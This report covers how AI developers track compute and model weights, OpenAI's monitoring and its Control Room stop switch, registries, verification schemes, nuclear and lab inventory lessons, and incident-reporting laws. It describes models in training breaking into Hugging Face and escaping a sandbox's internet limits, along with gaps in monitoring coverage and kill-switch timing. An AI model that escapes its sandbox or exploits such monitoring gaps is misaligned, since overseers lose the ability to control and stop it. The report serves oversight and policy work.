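The scheduler's log is the natural place to start because it lists who requested which chips and when. But it omits programs started directly on a machine, so the developer should compare it with sources that don't depend on the scheduler, such as the chips' activity counters, the electricity meters and, for rented machines, the cloud provider's bill. If a chip's counter shows activity while the scheduler lists the chip as idle, the developer should find out why.

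A false label is harder to catch. If an employee registers a training job as an evaluation, the recorded chip-hours still match the total used. The job's output reveals the false label, because evaluations produce scores and don't need to save new weights. An employee could also ask for more chips than a declared run needs and use the spare ones for something else. The estimate based on parameters and tokens can reveal a large surplus, but a small one would look like ordinary inefficiency.

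### OpenAI's review under pressure

OpenAI had to take stock of its research computing quickly after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, says the company paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for every run that could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. OpenAI soon restored a more limited way to execute code, and staff then reviewed each workload to decide whether it could safely resume. Some resumed under the new controls, others needed changes first, and a significant number were still on hold when the statement came out.

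OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

A review like this can only cover the workloads that staff know about. OpenAI did not say in August how many workloads there were, or whether the review found anything unexpected. It did acknowledge that its monitoring had focused on internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning, and had not covered every run that used tools. The new rule required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, its cheaper line. For Astra, its flagship, the rule covered all tool use.

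Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that OpenAI was monitoring all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations by the end of October. By then, outside testers had estimated that only about 75% to 94% of the traffic from the company's more powerful internal agents was eligible for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*.

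Monitoring also needs someone who will act on its alerts. In September, a model in training found a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions and used it to query an outside chatbot. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff were unsure whether it was supposed to stop, and someone ended it by hand two and a half hours later.

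A run record should therefore name the people who may stop the run and specify what happens if they cannot decide. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. On 28 September the company proposed a further rule that would pause a run automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. That rule would not have helped in the September case, because someone had acknowledged the alert within minutes.

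The proposal appeared in OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI wants safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and several senior managers, including the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, could each veto the run. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the vetoes but would ideally also give them to the board and members of the technical staff, so that they are not all held at one level of management. The managers in charge of a run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews, so the "accountable owner" field would have some consequence for the person named in it.

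### A central switch for research jobs

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, which combines a register of research jobs with a way to stop them. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. When a researcher starts a job, the job requests an ID from Control Room. Each time the job needs output from a model, it sends this ID to the inference engine, the software that runs the model. The engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue, and refuses the request if a monitoring system has ordered the job to stop. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent must also have an approved safety case.

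OpenAI put the switch in the inference engine because researchers write the code for their own experiments and change it often, and any edit could break a switch placed there. The company has far fewer versions of the engine and manages them centrally. If Control Room fails, the engines refuse all requests until it is back, so an attacker cannot remove a job from its control by disabling it.

A stop takes up to 35 seconds because the engines temporarily store recent permissions instead of checking each request. OpenAI is working to remove the delay. But the 35 seconds start when Control Room receives the order, and in September almost all the lost time came before anyone gave the order. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* points out that the system also does nothing to prevent a model from attempting something risky.

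Control Room is a complete register only if every engine uses it. Diario TI reports that OpenAI continually searches for engines started without Control Room, by accident or on purpose. This is the same kind of reconciliation as a scan for unregistered checkpoints. Ordinary pre-training learns from existing text and does not need output from an inference engine, so Control Room might also miss a secret pre-training job, although chip-hour accounts would still show it.

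### Registering models and runs with a government

For a little over a year, US developers had to tell the federal government about their largest training runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report current and planned training, who owned and possessed the model weights, how they protected the training and the weights, and the results of safety tests.

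The order also required anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second to report its location and total computing power. The cluster in the example above, with 100,000 chips at 10^15 operations per second each, reaches exactly that figure. With both kinds of report, the government could have roughly compared the training runs that companies declared with the machines they owned. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

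Even at its strictest, the order required companies to report who possessed the weights, but not to list the copies. These reports would have helped officials know which companies to call after a theft, but not find the stolen weights.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The example cluster would reach it in under three days. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Since developers plan large runs in advance, the notice can be due before training begins. The Commission keeps a public list of these models. The list is organized by model, so a developer does not have to register each later run or internal variant separately.

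In *AI Model Registries* (2024), McKernon, Glasser and colleagues proposed national registries of frontier models. Developers would register facts such as a model's architecture, its size, and the computing power and data used to train it. The proposal aims to give governments information comparable to what they already have about other high-impact industries, without exposing trade secrets. Governments would enforce registration mainly by requiring other businesses to use only registered models, with fines as a fallback. This gives a developer a strong reason to register a model it wants to sell, but much less reason to register one it keeps for its own use.

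The FRONTIER Act, a US bill, also includes a registry. What such a registry can reveal depends largely on whether it covers models or training runs. A list of models is short and easy to keep up to date, but models are usually added late in their development. Listing runs would give earlier warning, but it would involve many more entries and require developers to tell the government about research that may not succeed.

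### Could outsiders check the declarations?

A registry relies on what companies choose to declare, so researchers have looked for ways to test the declarations. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit published the best-known scheme, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) It has four steps:

1. At intervals, software built into each chip saves a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory.
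2. The developer keeps a transcript of each declared run, including the data, the settings and regular checkpoints.
3. An inspector picks chips at random and asks which declared run explains each fingerprint.
4. The inspector repeats short stretches of that run, starting from one checkpoint, to see whether they lead to the next.

Inspectors can probably detect a hidden run by sampling a small share of the chips. If the run occupies 2,000 of 100,000 chips, or 2%, the chance that a random sample of 150 chips misses it is 0.98^150, about 5%, provided the chips saved fingerprints while the run was under way. Repeating the work takes more computing power. An inspector with 1,000 of the same chips would need a month to repeat 1% of the 30-day run.

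Repeating stretches of a training run may not show whether the developer's record is accurate. Large groups of chips do not always add numbers in the same order, so rounding makes the results differ slightly. The inspector has to allow for small differences, and a dishonest developer can try to keep a forgery within that margin. Researchers have already forged some earlier kinds of training proof using less computing power than honest training would take. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes ways to catch many such forgeries, partly by relying on a model's tendency to memorize data it has just been trained on. These methods were tested on language models far smaller than today's frontier models.

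Reinforcement learning probably makes a training run even harder to repeat. The model's attempts depend on chance and on how programs in the sandbox respond, so an inspector would need a complete record of both. The inspector would also need copies of the checkpoints, and the developer is trying to limit how many copies exist. Checking the run on the developer's premises would reduce the risk from extra copies, but the inspector would then have to trust the developer's machines.

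Compute accounting doesn't require examining a model's weights. An outsider adds up chip purchases, cloud bills and electricity use, and compares the total with the declared runs. This could reveal a large undeclared data centre, but it is much less effective at finding a hidden run inside a declared one. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, a cluster of 100,000 chips uses 140 megawatts. A hidden run on 2,000 of them uses 2.8 megawatts, which is hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations. A developer could also claim that chips used for training were serving customers. This claim is harder to disprove for reinforcement learning, because much of that training consists of running the model, as serving customers does.

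Outside assessors can check more when the company cooperates. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI agreed in November to give four organisations access to internal resources such as checkpoints, source code and training data, and one of them will examine its largest reinforcement learning run. With that access, assessors can test whether a run matches its record. To find a run that has no record, they would also need scheduler logs and chip counters for the whole cluster, and a reliable list of the clusters the company uses.

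## What inventories achieved in nuclear, biological and secret work

Nuclear plants, high-security biology laboratories and military code offices have kept strict inventories for decades, and their experience suggests what an AI developer can expect from an inventory. Plutonium is the simplest case because nobody can copy it. A virus is closer to model weights because a thief can grow more from a trace. A secret code is closer still because a spy can photograph it and return the original.

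### How a nuclear plant balances its books

A plant that handles plutonium takes stock at intervals, usually once a year, and works out a material balance:

opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg, ships 7,900 kg and finds 590 kg at the end, 10 kg is unaccounted for. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear plants to check that nobody diverts material to weapons, treats this difference according to the plutonium's form. Under the IAEA's 2022 glossary, a store of sealed, numbered items should show no difference, and any difference needs investigating. A plant that handles powders and liquids should expect some difference every time because its measurements are never exact.

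Measurement is hardest at reprocessing plants, which dissolve used reactor fuel in acid to recover the plutonium and uranium. The IAEA expects plutonium measurements there to have a standard deviation of about 1%, meaning that about two thirds of results fall within 1% of the true value. For a plant that handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, that is 80 kg. This is ten times the IAEA's "significant quantity" of 8 kg, the approximate amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb.

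Suppose the plant sounds an alarm when more than 132 kg is missing, a level that measurement error alone would reach about once in 20 years. If someone steals 8 kg, the chance of an alarm that year rises from 5% to about 6%. For a 95% chance of an alarm, the thief would have to take about 263 kg, enough for more than 30 bombs by the IAEA's measure. Similarly, the physicist Marvin Miller calculated in 1990 that yearly stocktaking at Rokkasho, a large Japanese reprocessing plant, could reliably detect only losses above 246 kg (cited in Lyman, 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*).

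Counting more often helps because less plutonium passes through the plant between counts. The table applies the same 1% error to shorter periods but leaves out the error in measuring what is still in the pipes and tanks, so the real figures would be worse.

| Time between counts | Plutonium handled | Standard deviation | Theft with a 95% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 263 kg |
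| One month | 667 kg | 6.7 kg | 22 kg |
| One week | 154 kg | 1.5 kg | 5 kg |

A weekly count would therefore catch someone who took 8 kg at once. But according to Lyman, a full stocktaking takes about a week, because staff have to clean out the equipment before they can measure what was in it. Operators can instead estimate the plant's contents from instruments while it runs, but less precisely. A thief could also take the 8 kg over a year, at about 150 grams a week.

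The timing matters because, by the IAEA's estimate, a country with everything else prepared could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days, and pure plutonium compounds in one to three weeks. The agency's traditional goal was to detect the loss of 8 kg of plutonium within a month, which a yearly material balance cannot do.

Inspectors have partly made up for this by comparing records that are hard to falsify together. *Lessons Learned in International Safeguards* (Ehinger and Johnson, 2009) describes a small German plant where inspectors copied readings from paper charts that tracked 25 tanks. The charts belonged to the operator, so inspectors could not be sure they were genuine. But liquid that leaves one tank has to turn up in another, so the operator would have needed to forge matching changes on several charts. An AI developer can create the same difficulty by having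 separate teams control the storage logs, the network counters and the key service. An insider who copies the weights would then have to alter all three consistently to hide it.

Ehinger and Johnson also write that inspectors used to learn of a new plant only six months before it opened. By then the plant was already built, so any measuring equipment the inspectors wanted had to be retrofitted. A developer that adds checkpoint registration to its training software after years of use will face the same kind of retrofitting.

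### Missing plutonium at Tokai

Two plants at Tokai, on Japan's Pacific coast, show how long a discrepancy can stay open even when nobody suspects theft.

One of them made reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium powder. Soon after it started up in 1988, the staff noticed that an unusual amount of powder was sticking to the inside of the gloveboxes, the sealed cabinets in which they handled it. By 1994 about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for. The operator could measure the powder in place, but with an uncertainty of about 15%, which on 69 kg is more than 10 kg. So although the missing plutonium was probably all in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not rule out that someone had taken enough for a bomb.

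The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open, and the operator resisted. A campaign group in Washington made the dispute public in 1994. Japanese officials insisted that they knew where the plutonium was and that inspectors had verified it that April. In a report carried by the anti-nuclear group WISE, a spokesman for the operator admitted: "We never expected so much plutonium would remain stuck in the production line." The operator then shut the plant, spent $100 million on cleaning out and replacing gloveboxes, and announced in November 1996 that the difference was below 10 kg, which is still around one significant quantity.

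The other discrepancy was at Tokai's reprocessing plant. In January 2003 the Japanese government disclosed that the plant had extracted 206 kg less plutonium since 1977 than had been calculated from the used fuel. The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003) reported that the government had explained most of the gap by April.

| Explanation | Plutonium |
|---|---|
| Went into liquid waste | 106 kg |
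| Decayed during storage | 29 kg |
| Probably stuck in discarded fuel tubes | 12 kg |
| Still unexplained | 59 kg |
| Total | 206 kg |

The remaining 59 kg is less than 1% of the 6.9 tonnes the plant had extracted, which is unremarkable for a reprocessing plant, but it is also more than seven significant quantities. Both the government and the IAEA were confident that nobody had removed any plutonium, and there is no evidence that anyone did. But Lyman doubts that the government could have known the explained amounts so precisely. The IAEA expects a 25% error for a store of nuclear waste, which would be about 26 kg on 106 kg.

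The accounts were also slow to change. According to UN News' *Nuclear material in Japan incorrectly measured in past, IAEA confirms*, the IAEA agreed with Japan in 1996 to sample the liquid waste and in 1998 passed on results that differed from the operator's figures. The public correction came about five years later.

### The leak at THORP

At the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant (THORP) in Sellafield, England, the accounts did show a real loss in time to limit it, but the staff did not believe them.

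THORP dissolved used fuel and pumped the liquid into one of two accountancy tanks, where staff weighed and sampled it. They compared the measured uranium and plutonium with the amounts expected from reactor records. In 2004 the feed pipe to one of these tanks began to crack. About 83,000 litres of highly radioactive liquid leaked onto the floor of a sealed, steel-lined room before anyone checked it. Livens and Bodel, in *Towards a simpler and safer nuclear sector*, estimate that the liquid contained 22 tonnes of uranium and 160 kg of plutonium, while Lyman gives 19 tonnes and 190 kg. Both plutonium figures equal at least 20 significant quantities.

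The trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International set out the warnings in order, drawing on the operator's own inquiry:

- In August 2004 the difference for one batch of fuel was 0.59%, just outside the normal range of plus or minus 0.45%. Nobody was worried.
- On 17 March 2005 the difference for the next batch was 3%. An independent check gave the same figure, but the staff assumed an error in the complicated calculation.
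- On 22 March the safeguards department met to discuss it. Early figures for a third batch looked normal, so work continued.
- On 13 and 14 April, final results showed differences of 3.9% and 9%. The second was 20 times the normal limit.
- On 15 April someone asked for a camera inspection over the weekend. Operations managers didn't know the reason for the request and put it off until Monday.
- On 20 April the camera found the liquid.

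Other evidence of a leak had been available for months. A sample taken from the floor of the room in August 2004 contained 50 grams of uranium per litre, which only a large leak could explain. A computer link was down, so the laboratory faxed the result for someone to type in, but nobody did until April 2005. The gauge that should have detected liquid on the floor had gone off more than 100 times in eight months, and operators had begun to ignore it.

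The inquiry found that everyone it interviewed had thought a loss on this scale must be a paperwork error. THORP was a modern plant with welded pipes, and the US Department of Energy's *Significant Radioactive Leak at Sellafield due to Operational Complacency* (2005) explains that staff also reasoned that the floor gauge would have warned them of any serious leak. The gauge was stuck, but the people who saw the accounts trusted it.

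The accounting also contributed to the leak. The tanks hung from rods so that staff could weigh them. Burrows, Phillips and Milliken (2006) write in *The Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield* that from 1996 the operators stirred the tanks for longer, and when only partly full, to see whether this would make the accounting measurements more accurate. The extra stirring shook the tanks and eventually broke the pipe. AI developers face a comparable risk if they let a scanner read every checkpoint in the company in order to hash it, because an intruder who takes over the scanner can read every checkpoint too.

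Opinions differ on how well the accounting system performed. Livens and Bodel point out that it was meant to show that nobody had diverted plutonium, not to monitor the plant. The calculations could take more than a month after a batch finished. On that view, it did better than anyone could reasonably have expected. Lyman is harsher, because in 2001 the operator had co-written a paper describing its near-real-time accounting as "fully operational". After the leak, the operator said the system was not designed to track material in anything like real time. European inspectors had access to the same data and apparently noticed nothing either.

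The delay would have been far more dangerous if the liquid had been stolen rather than leaking from a broken pipe. A developer that finds an unexplained read of its weights will be tempted in the same way, because most such reads are harmless mistakes. A deadline like the one OpenAI set for its most serious alerts would suit these reads too, even when the security team is sure that theft is impossible.

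### A copied file leaves the balance at zero

Taking inventory of model weights is more like counting numbered items than measuring liquid in a tank. Each checkpoint has its own hash, and a scan either finds it or doesn't, so measurement error can't hide a loss.

Suppose a developer starts the month with ten registered copies of a model. It approves two more and deletes one, and a scan at the end of the month finds eleven:

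10 + 2 − 1 − 11 = 0

The balance would still be zero if an intruder had also sent a copy to a server abroad. Stealing plutonium does change the stock, but the accounting can still miss the theft because the measurements are too coarse.

A balance can also be negative, when staff find more than the records list. In a plutonium plant this is often measurement error, but for model weights it means there is an unregistered copy inside the company.

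The closest equivalent to a plutonium balance for model weights would be an account of the data leaving the company. A developer can count outgoing bytes exactly but cannot always explain them. The chatbot in the earlier example sent out 60 gigabytes a day. If the developer can match 99% of that to real answers for real users, 0.6 gigabytes a day remain unexplained, and a thief who stayed within that amount would need more than two years to take a 500-gigabyte copy of the model. At a service with a hundred times the traffic, a thief could take the copy within the same 1% in a little over eight days, so, as at Rokkasho, a small unexplained share of a very large flow can hide a serious loss.

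Physical hardware is easier to fit into the nuclear model. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looked for AI equivalents of 24 IAEA methods. As an equivalent of the list of nuclear material that every plant has to submit, Krawec proposes a confidential list of the chips, servers, storage and network equipment in a data centre. This avoids the copying problem, since a stolen chip would be missing from its rack. Krawec rates the idea's feasibility as low for now, because no international body has the power to demand such lists. The list also wouldn't show which weights are on the machines.

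### Vials in the freezer

Biological laboratories have a problem much closer to the developer's. A scientist can take a drop from a vial of bacteria, put the vial back and grow as much as they like from the drop without changing the number of vials.

The United States nevertheless requires laboratories to keep inventories of "select agents", an official list of viruses, bacteria and toxins that could seriously threaten people, animals or crops. Congress tightened the rules in 2002, after someone posted letters containing anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001. Laboratories must register with the government, and their staff must pass a federal background check before handling anything on the list.

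For each agent in long-term storage, the laboratory records the strain, where it came from, how many containers arrived and which freezer or other storage unit holds them. It also records who took a container out, why, and who returned it. Cultures in current use are exempt from this detailed inventory because their quantity changes by the hour. Toxins are poisons and do not multiply, so the laboratory also has to record the current amount of each.

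A laboratory must recount its stored collection when the collection moves, when the scientist in charge of it arrives or leaves, and after a theft or loss. The change of scientist mattered at Fort Detrick in Maryland, home of the US Army's main laboratory for infectious diseases. Early in 2009 a spot check there found 20 vials of a virus in a box that should have held 16. The commander suspended most work with select agents and ordered staff to go through every freezer.

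The count took about four months and found more than 9,200 vials that were not in the database, which had listed about 66,000. Some held Ebola virus or anthrax bacteria. Many were old working stocks that scientists had left behind when they retired or moved on, and a few samples dated back to the Korean War. The laboratory destroyed about half of the vials it found. Army officials thought it very unlikely that anyone had taken any, but they could not be certain, because nobody would have noticed if an unlisted vial went missing.

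On 1 July 2014, a government scientist found an even older collection while clearing out a cold room on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), near Washington. Boxes at the back held 327 vials, some labelled as smallpox and apparently from the 1950s. Under an international agreement, only two laboratories may keep smallpox virus, one in Atlanta and one in Siberia. Tests showed that the virus in two of the vials could still grow. It had survived for decades while every inventory of the world's smallpox omitted it, and no reconciliation had revealed the error because nobody had searched that room. NIH then searched its other laboratories and found more forgotten material, including ricin, a plant poison.

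In September 2009, a few months after the Fort Detrick count, a committee of the US National Research Council advised the government not to require laboratories to count vials, although these discoveries seem to support doing so. In *Responsible Research with Biological Select Agents and Toxins*, the committee argued that counts of agents that replicate are unreliable and give a false sense of security. It made an exception for shipments between sites. Otherwise, it wanted laboratories to record which agents they had, where they kept them, who had access and what the agents were for, and to concentrate on controlling access.

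The anthrax letters support the committee's point. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at Fort Detrick, had sent them, using spores grown from a flask in his charge. Ivins died in 2008 before any trial, and a later National Research Council review found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove the flask was the source. If the FBI was right, the person responsible for the flask took a sample and left the flask in place, so a recount would have found no flask missing.

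But the committee's proposal is hard to separate from counting, because a laboratory cannot control access to a vial it has forgotten about, and it discovers such vials by comparing the contents of its freezers with a list. Counts also reveal ordinary losses. In March 2013, a laboratory in Galveston, Texas, noticed that one of its five vials of Guanarito virus, which causes a deadly fever, was missing. Officials thought that staff had most likely destroyed it by accident. A year later, the Pasteur Institute in Paris found during a routine inventory that 2,349 tubes containing fragments of the SARS virus were missing. The institute said the fragments could not infect anyone.

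The sensible compromise seems to be using counts to find things, without treating a correct count as proof that nobody has taken anything. For model weights, this favours frequent searches for unlisted checkpoints over elaborate certificates that all the listed ones are present. The committee's four items are close to what a weight inventory records anyway.

### Codes that someone photographed

Military codes depend on keys, which are secret settings or numbers that sender and receiver share. Anyone who has a day's key can read that day's messages. For much of the Cold War, keys came as printed lists or cards, so key inventories listed paper items that someone could copy.

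The armed forces account for such material strictly. Each item has a number, and a named custodian signs for it. Staff compare the holdings with the records at regular intervals and whenever the custodian changes. When a key expires, two people destroy it and both sign the record. For top-secret keys, US rules also require "two-person integrity", which means nobody may be alone with the key. The safe has two locks, and no single person can open both.

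John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, evaded the accounting for about 17 years. From late 1967 he photographed key lists with a miniature camera and sold the pictures to the Soviet Union. The lists went back in the safe, so the inventory balanced. For part of this time, Walker was the custodian of his ship's code material. After leaving the Navy in 1976, he relied on Jerry Whitworth, a friend who was still serving, to photograph more. No inventory check exposed them, and the FBI arrested Walker in May 1985 because his former wife had reported him.

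Walker's case is the clearest warning for a weight inventory, because every key was present although the Soviet Union had a copy. It also suggests defences beyond counting. A second person in the room makes photography risky, unless that person is a friend or a subordinate who has learned not to ask questions. Someone other than the custodian should also check the holdings. For the same reason, the engineer who manages a developer's weight storage shouldn't be the one who explains unusual reads from it.

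Packaging can also help reveal copying. The armed forces later put many paper keys in sealed plastic canisters that release one strip at a time. A spy who wanted to photograph next month's keys would have to pull the strips out early and couldn't put them back, so the copying would leave a physical trace. The hardware described earlier, which decrypts the weights only inside a sealed part of a chip, is meant to do something similar for AI models.

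Cryptographic keys have the advantage of expiring. A key list that Walker photographed was useful only for messages sent while it was in force, so the Soviet Union had to keep paying him for new ones, and each delivery was another chance to catch him. A thief needs to steal model weights only once, because they don't expire.

### The disks that never existed

In July 2004, an inventory at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, which designs nuclear weapons, found that two computer disks with secret data were missing. In the same week, a laser injured a student's eye. The director, Pete Nanos, stopped nearly all work at the laboratory, citing both security and safety.

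Investigators spent months looking for the disks and concluded in January 2005 that they had never existed. They appeared in the inventory because staff had prepared bar codes for them and entered the codes. The US Government Accountability Office later reported two estimates of the shutdown's cost: about $121 million from the laboratory and as much as $370 million from the federal agency supervising it. Not all of this was due to the disks, because the laboratory also used the time to review its safety procedures.

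The laboratory was right not to ignore the gap, because accounts alone could not show whether an alarming figure was a clerical error. The Los Alamos gap was one, but THORP's staff wrongly assumed the same of their own figure. Evidence of how each entry had come about would have helped at Los Alamos. If the system had created an entry only when a computer actually wrote a disk, the two false entries could not have appeared. This is a good reason for training software to register a checkpoint only after it has saved and hashed the files, and to keep the log of that save. If a checkpoint later seems to be missing, the log would show whether it ever existed.

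The laboratory also had a theft that its disk inventory could not have revealed, because the originals all stayed where they should have been. In October 2006, police on a drugs call at a trailer in the town of Los Alamos found a portable memory stick with secret documents from the laboratory. A contractor's employee who was scanning old files had copied the documents and taken the copies home.

### Which losses a count reveals

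The same pattern would probably hold for model weights.

| What happens to the weights | Does a count of copies reveal it? | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Staff forget an old checkpoint | Yes, if they search that machine | Fort Detrick and NIH |
| A backup drive disappears | Yes | The virus vial in Galveston |
| Someone registers a file that no job saved | Yes, but it looks like a loss | Los Alamos, 2004 |
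| An approved user makes a copy and takes it away | No | Walker; Los Alamos, 2006 |
| An intruder sends a copy out over the network | No | None of these; access logs may show it |

Finding forgotten copies also helps prevent theft, even though an inventory would not catch an intruder. If a developer deletes 40 old checkpoints from a poorly guarded server, a later intruder cannot steal them. Having fewer copies also makes it easier to monitor every read of those that remain.

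To counter deliberate copying, these sectors relied on restricting access to the material and watching for odd behaviour, with mixed success. A former wife exposed the Walker case, and a police call about drugs led to the discovery of the 2006 theft at Los Alamos. The inventory system uncovered neither. A developer therefore needs a way for employees, relatives, cloud providers and strangers to report seeing its weights where they don't belong, and an up-to-date inventory to identify quickly which copy they have found.

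## Which events a developer must report

Suppose a stranger emails a frontier developer to say that someone on a hacking forum is selling its newest model. The email could be a hoax, the seller could have renamed an old open-weight model, or the file could be genuine. Staff have to find out which, and then the company has to decide whether the law requires it to tell anyone.

### From an alert to a report

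OpenAI outlines its AI Safety Incident Response Plan in its Frontier Governance Framework. Warnings can come from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press, or from the company's own review of activity on and off its platform. Staff then decide whether a warning describes an AI safety incident, how severe it is and which teams need to know.

A response team investigates an incident's cause, extent and effects, and contains the damage if necessary. The company also works out whether any law requires a report, and whether it should contact anyone else, for example because of a voluntary commitment. If a report is due, staff write it from the investigation's findings.

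OpenAI's plan covers more kinds of incident than the laws do, and the company chose its definitions to help staff make operational decisions. That seems sensible, since an engineer who finds an open storage account should close it before anyone works out whether Californian law applies. Because the plan is broader, OpenAI's internal list of incidents will probably be longer than the list any government receives, and outsiders cannot tell by how much.

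The outline gives no severity levels and does not name the person who makes the final decision to report. It also puts the legal analysis after the investigation. If they happen in that order, the lawyers might not hear about an incident until much of the time for reporting it has passed. OpenAI has a separate Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan, which may cover some reportable events. Weight theft could fall under either plan, so each team might assume the other is handling it.

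Triage can fail even when the warning is correct. At THORP, staff saw accurate figures for the missing plutonium but attributed them to a calculation error. A developer can reduce this risk by requiring evidence before anyone closes an alert as harmless. A small sample of the file on the forum might be enough to check it. If the sample's numbers match a registered checkpoint, the seller has at least part of the real model, and the inventory shows which copies it could have come from.

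### California's injury test

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident". The text of the law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- Someone accesses, changes or takes a frontier model's weights without permission, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
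- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

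A developer therefore does not have to report the theft of its weights until the theft leads to someone's injury or death. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* notes that late amendments added this condition. The condition is hard to apply because a thief might take months to do anything harmful with the model, and the developer would then have to learn that someone had been hurt and connect the injury to its own weights. By then, a report would do little to help contain the theft.

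The deception trigger does not require an injury. If nobody is hurt, a developer may therefore have to report that a model deceived its monitoring system, but not that a foreign intelligence service stole the model's weights.

The definition of a frontier model leaves another gap because it covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations. In the earlier example of a 30-day training run, the total on day 28 is still 0.97 × 10^26. Under a literal reading, a checkpoint stolen from that day is not a frontier model. A court might well reject that reading, since the law already treats the company as a frontier developer once it starts such a run. California encourages reports about models below the threshold but does not require them.

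SB 53 is under pressure to change. OpenAI called for an amendment in August 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom issued an order in September, and recommendations followed in November. The law also has a yearly review, starting by January 2027. That review covers only the definitions of a frontier model and of the two classes of developer, so changing what counts as an incident would take a new bill.

### New York, Illinois and the EU

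New York's RAISE Act originally defined incidents more broadly. It counted theft of the weights, or a model acting on its own initiative, as an incident if the event clearly showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Later amendments brought the act close to California's law, and the amended definition appears to share California's injury test. Illinois added a third similar state law, SB 315, in 2026.

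The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that results in a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) points out that compromising an AI system does not count under this definition unless it leads to one of those harms.

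For developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, the European Commission's Safety & Security Chapter also lists serious cybersecurity breaches as events to report, including theft of the model's weights and cases where the model copies itself out of the developer's systems. A company that follows the chapter would report stolen weights even if no one had been hurt yet, although the word "serious" leaves some room for judgement.

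It is less clear whether a developer must report incidents involving a model it has not released. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that a model's escape during an internal test falls under the exemption. A regulator could reply that the test was taking place in real-world conditions once the model reached someone else's server.

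### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill repeats California's four triggers almost word for word, but it omits the condition that the theft of weights or loss of control result in death or bodily injury, so developers would have to report both events even if no one was hurt.

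The rest of the bill sets duties that grow with the developer's size (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

| Class of developer | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over the past three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish a safety framework; pass a yearly outside audit; register; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
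| Very large | Over the past three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Keep a licensed verification organisation, which can see unredacted records at any time |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive the reports and license the verifiers. A developer that broke the reporting rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also order a developer to suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that the Secretary found to pose an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewal only on a new finding. A developer that defied an order would face penalties of up to $10 million a day, and criminal charges if it did so wilfully.

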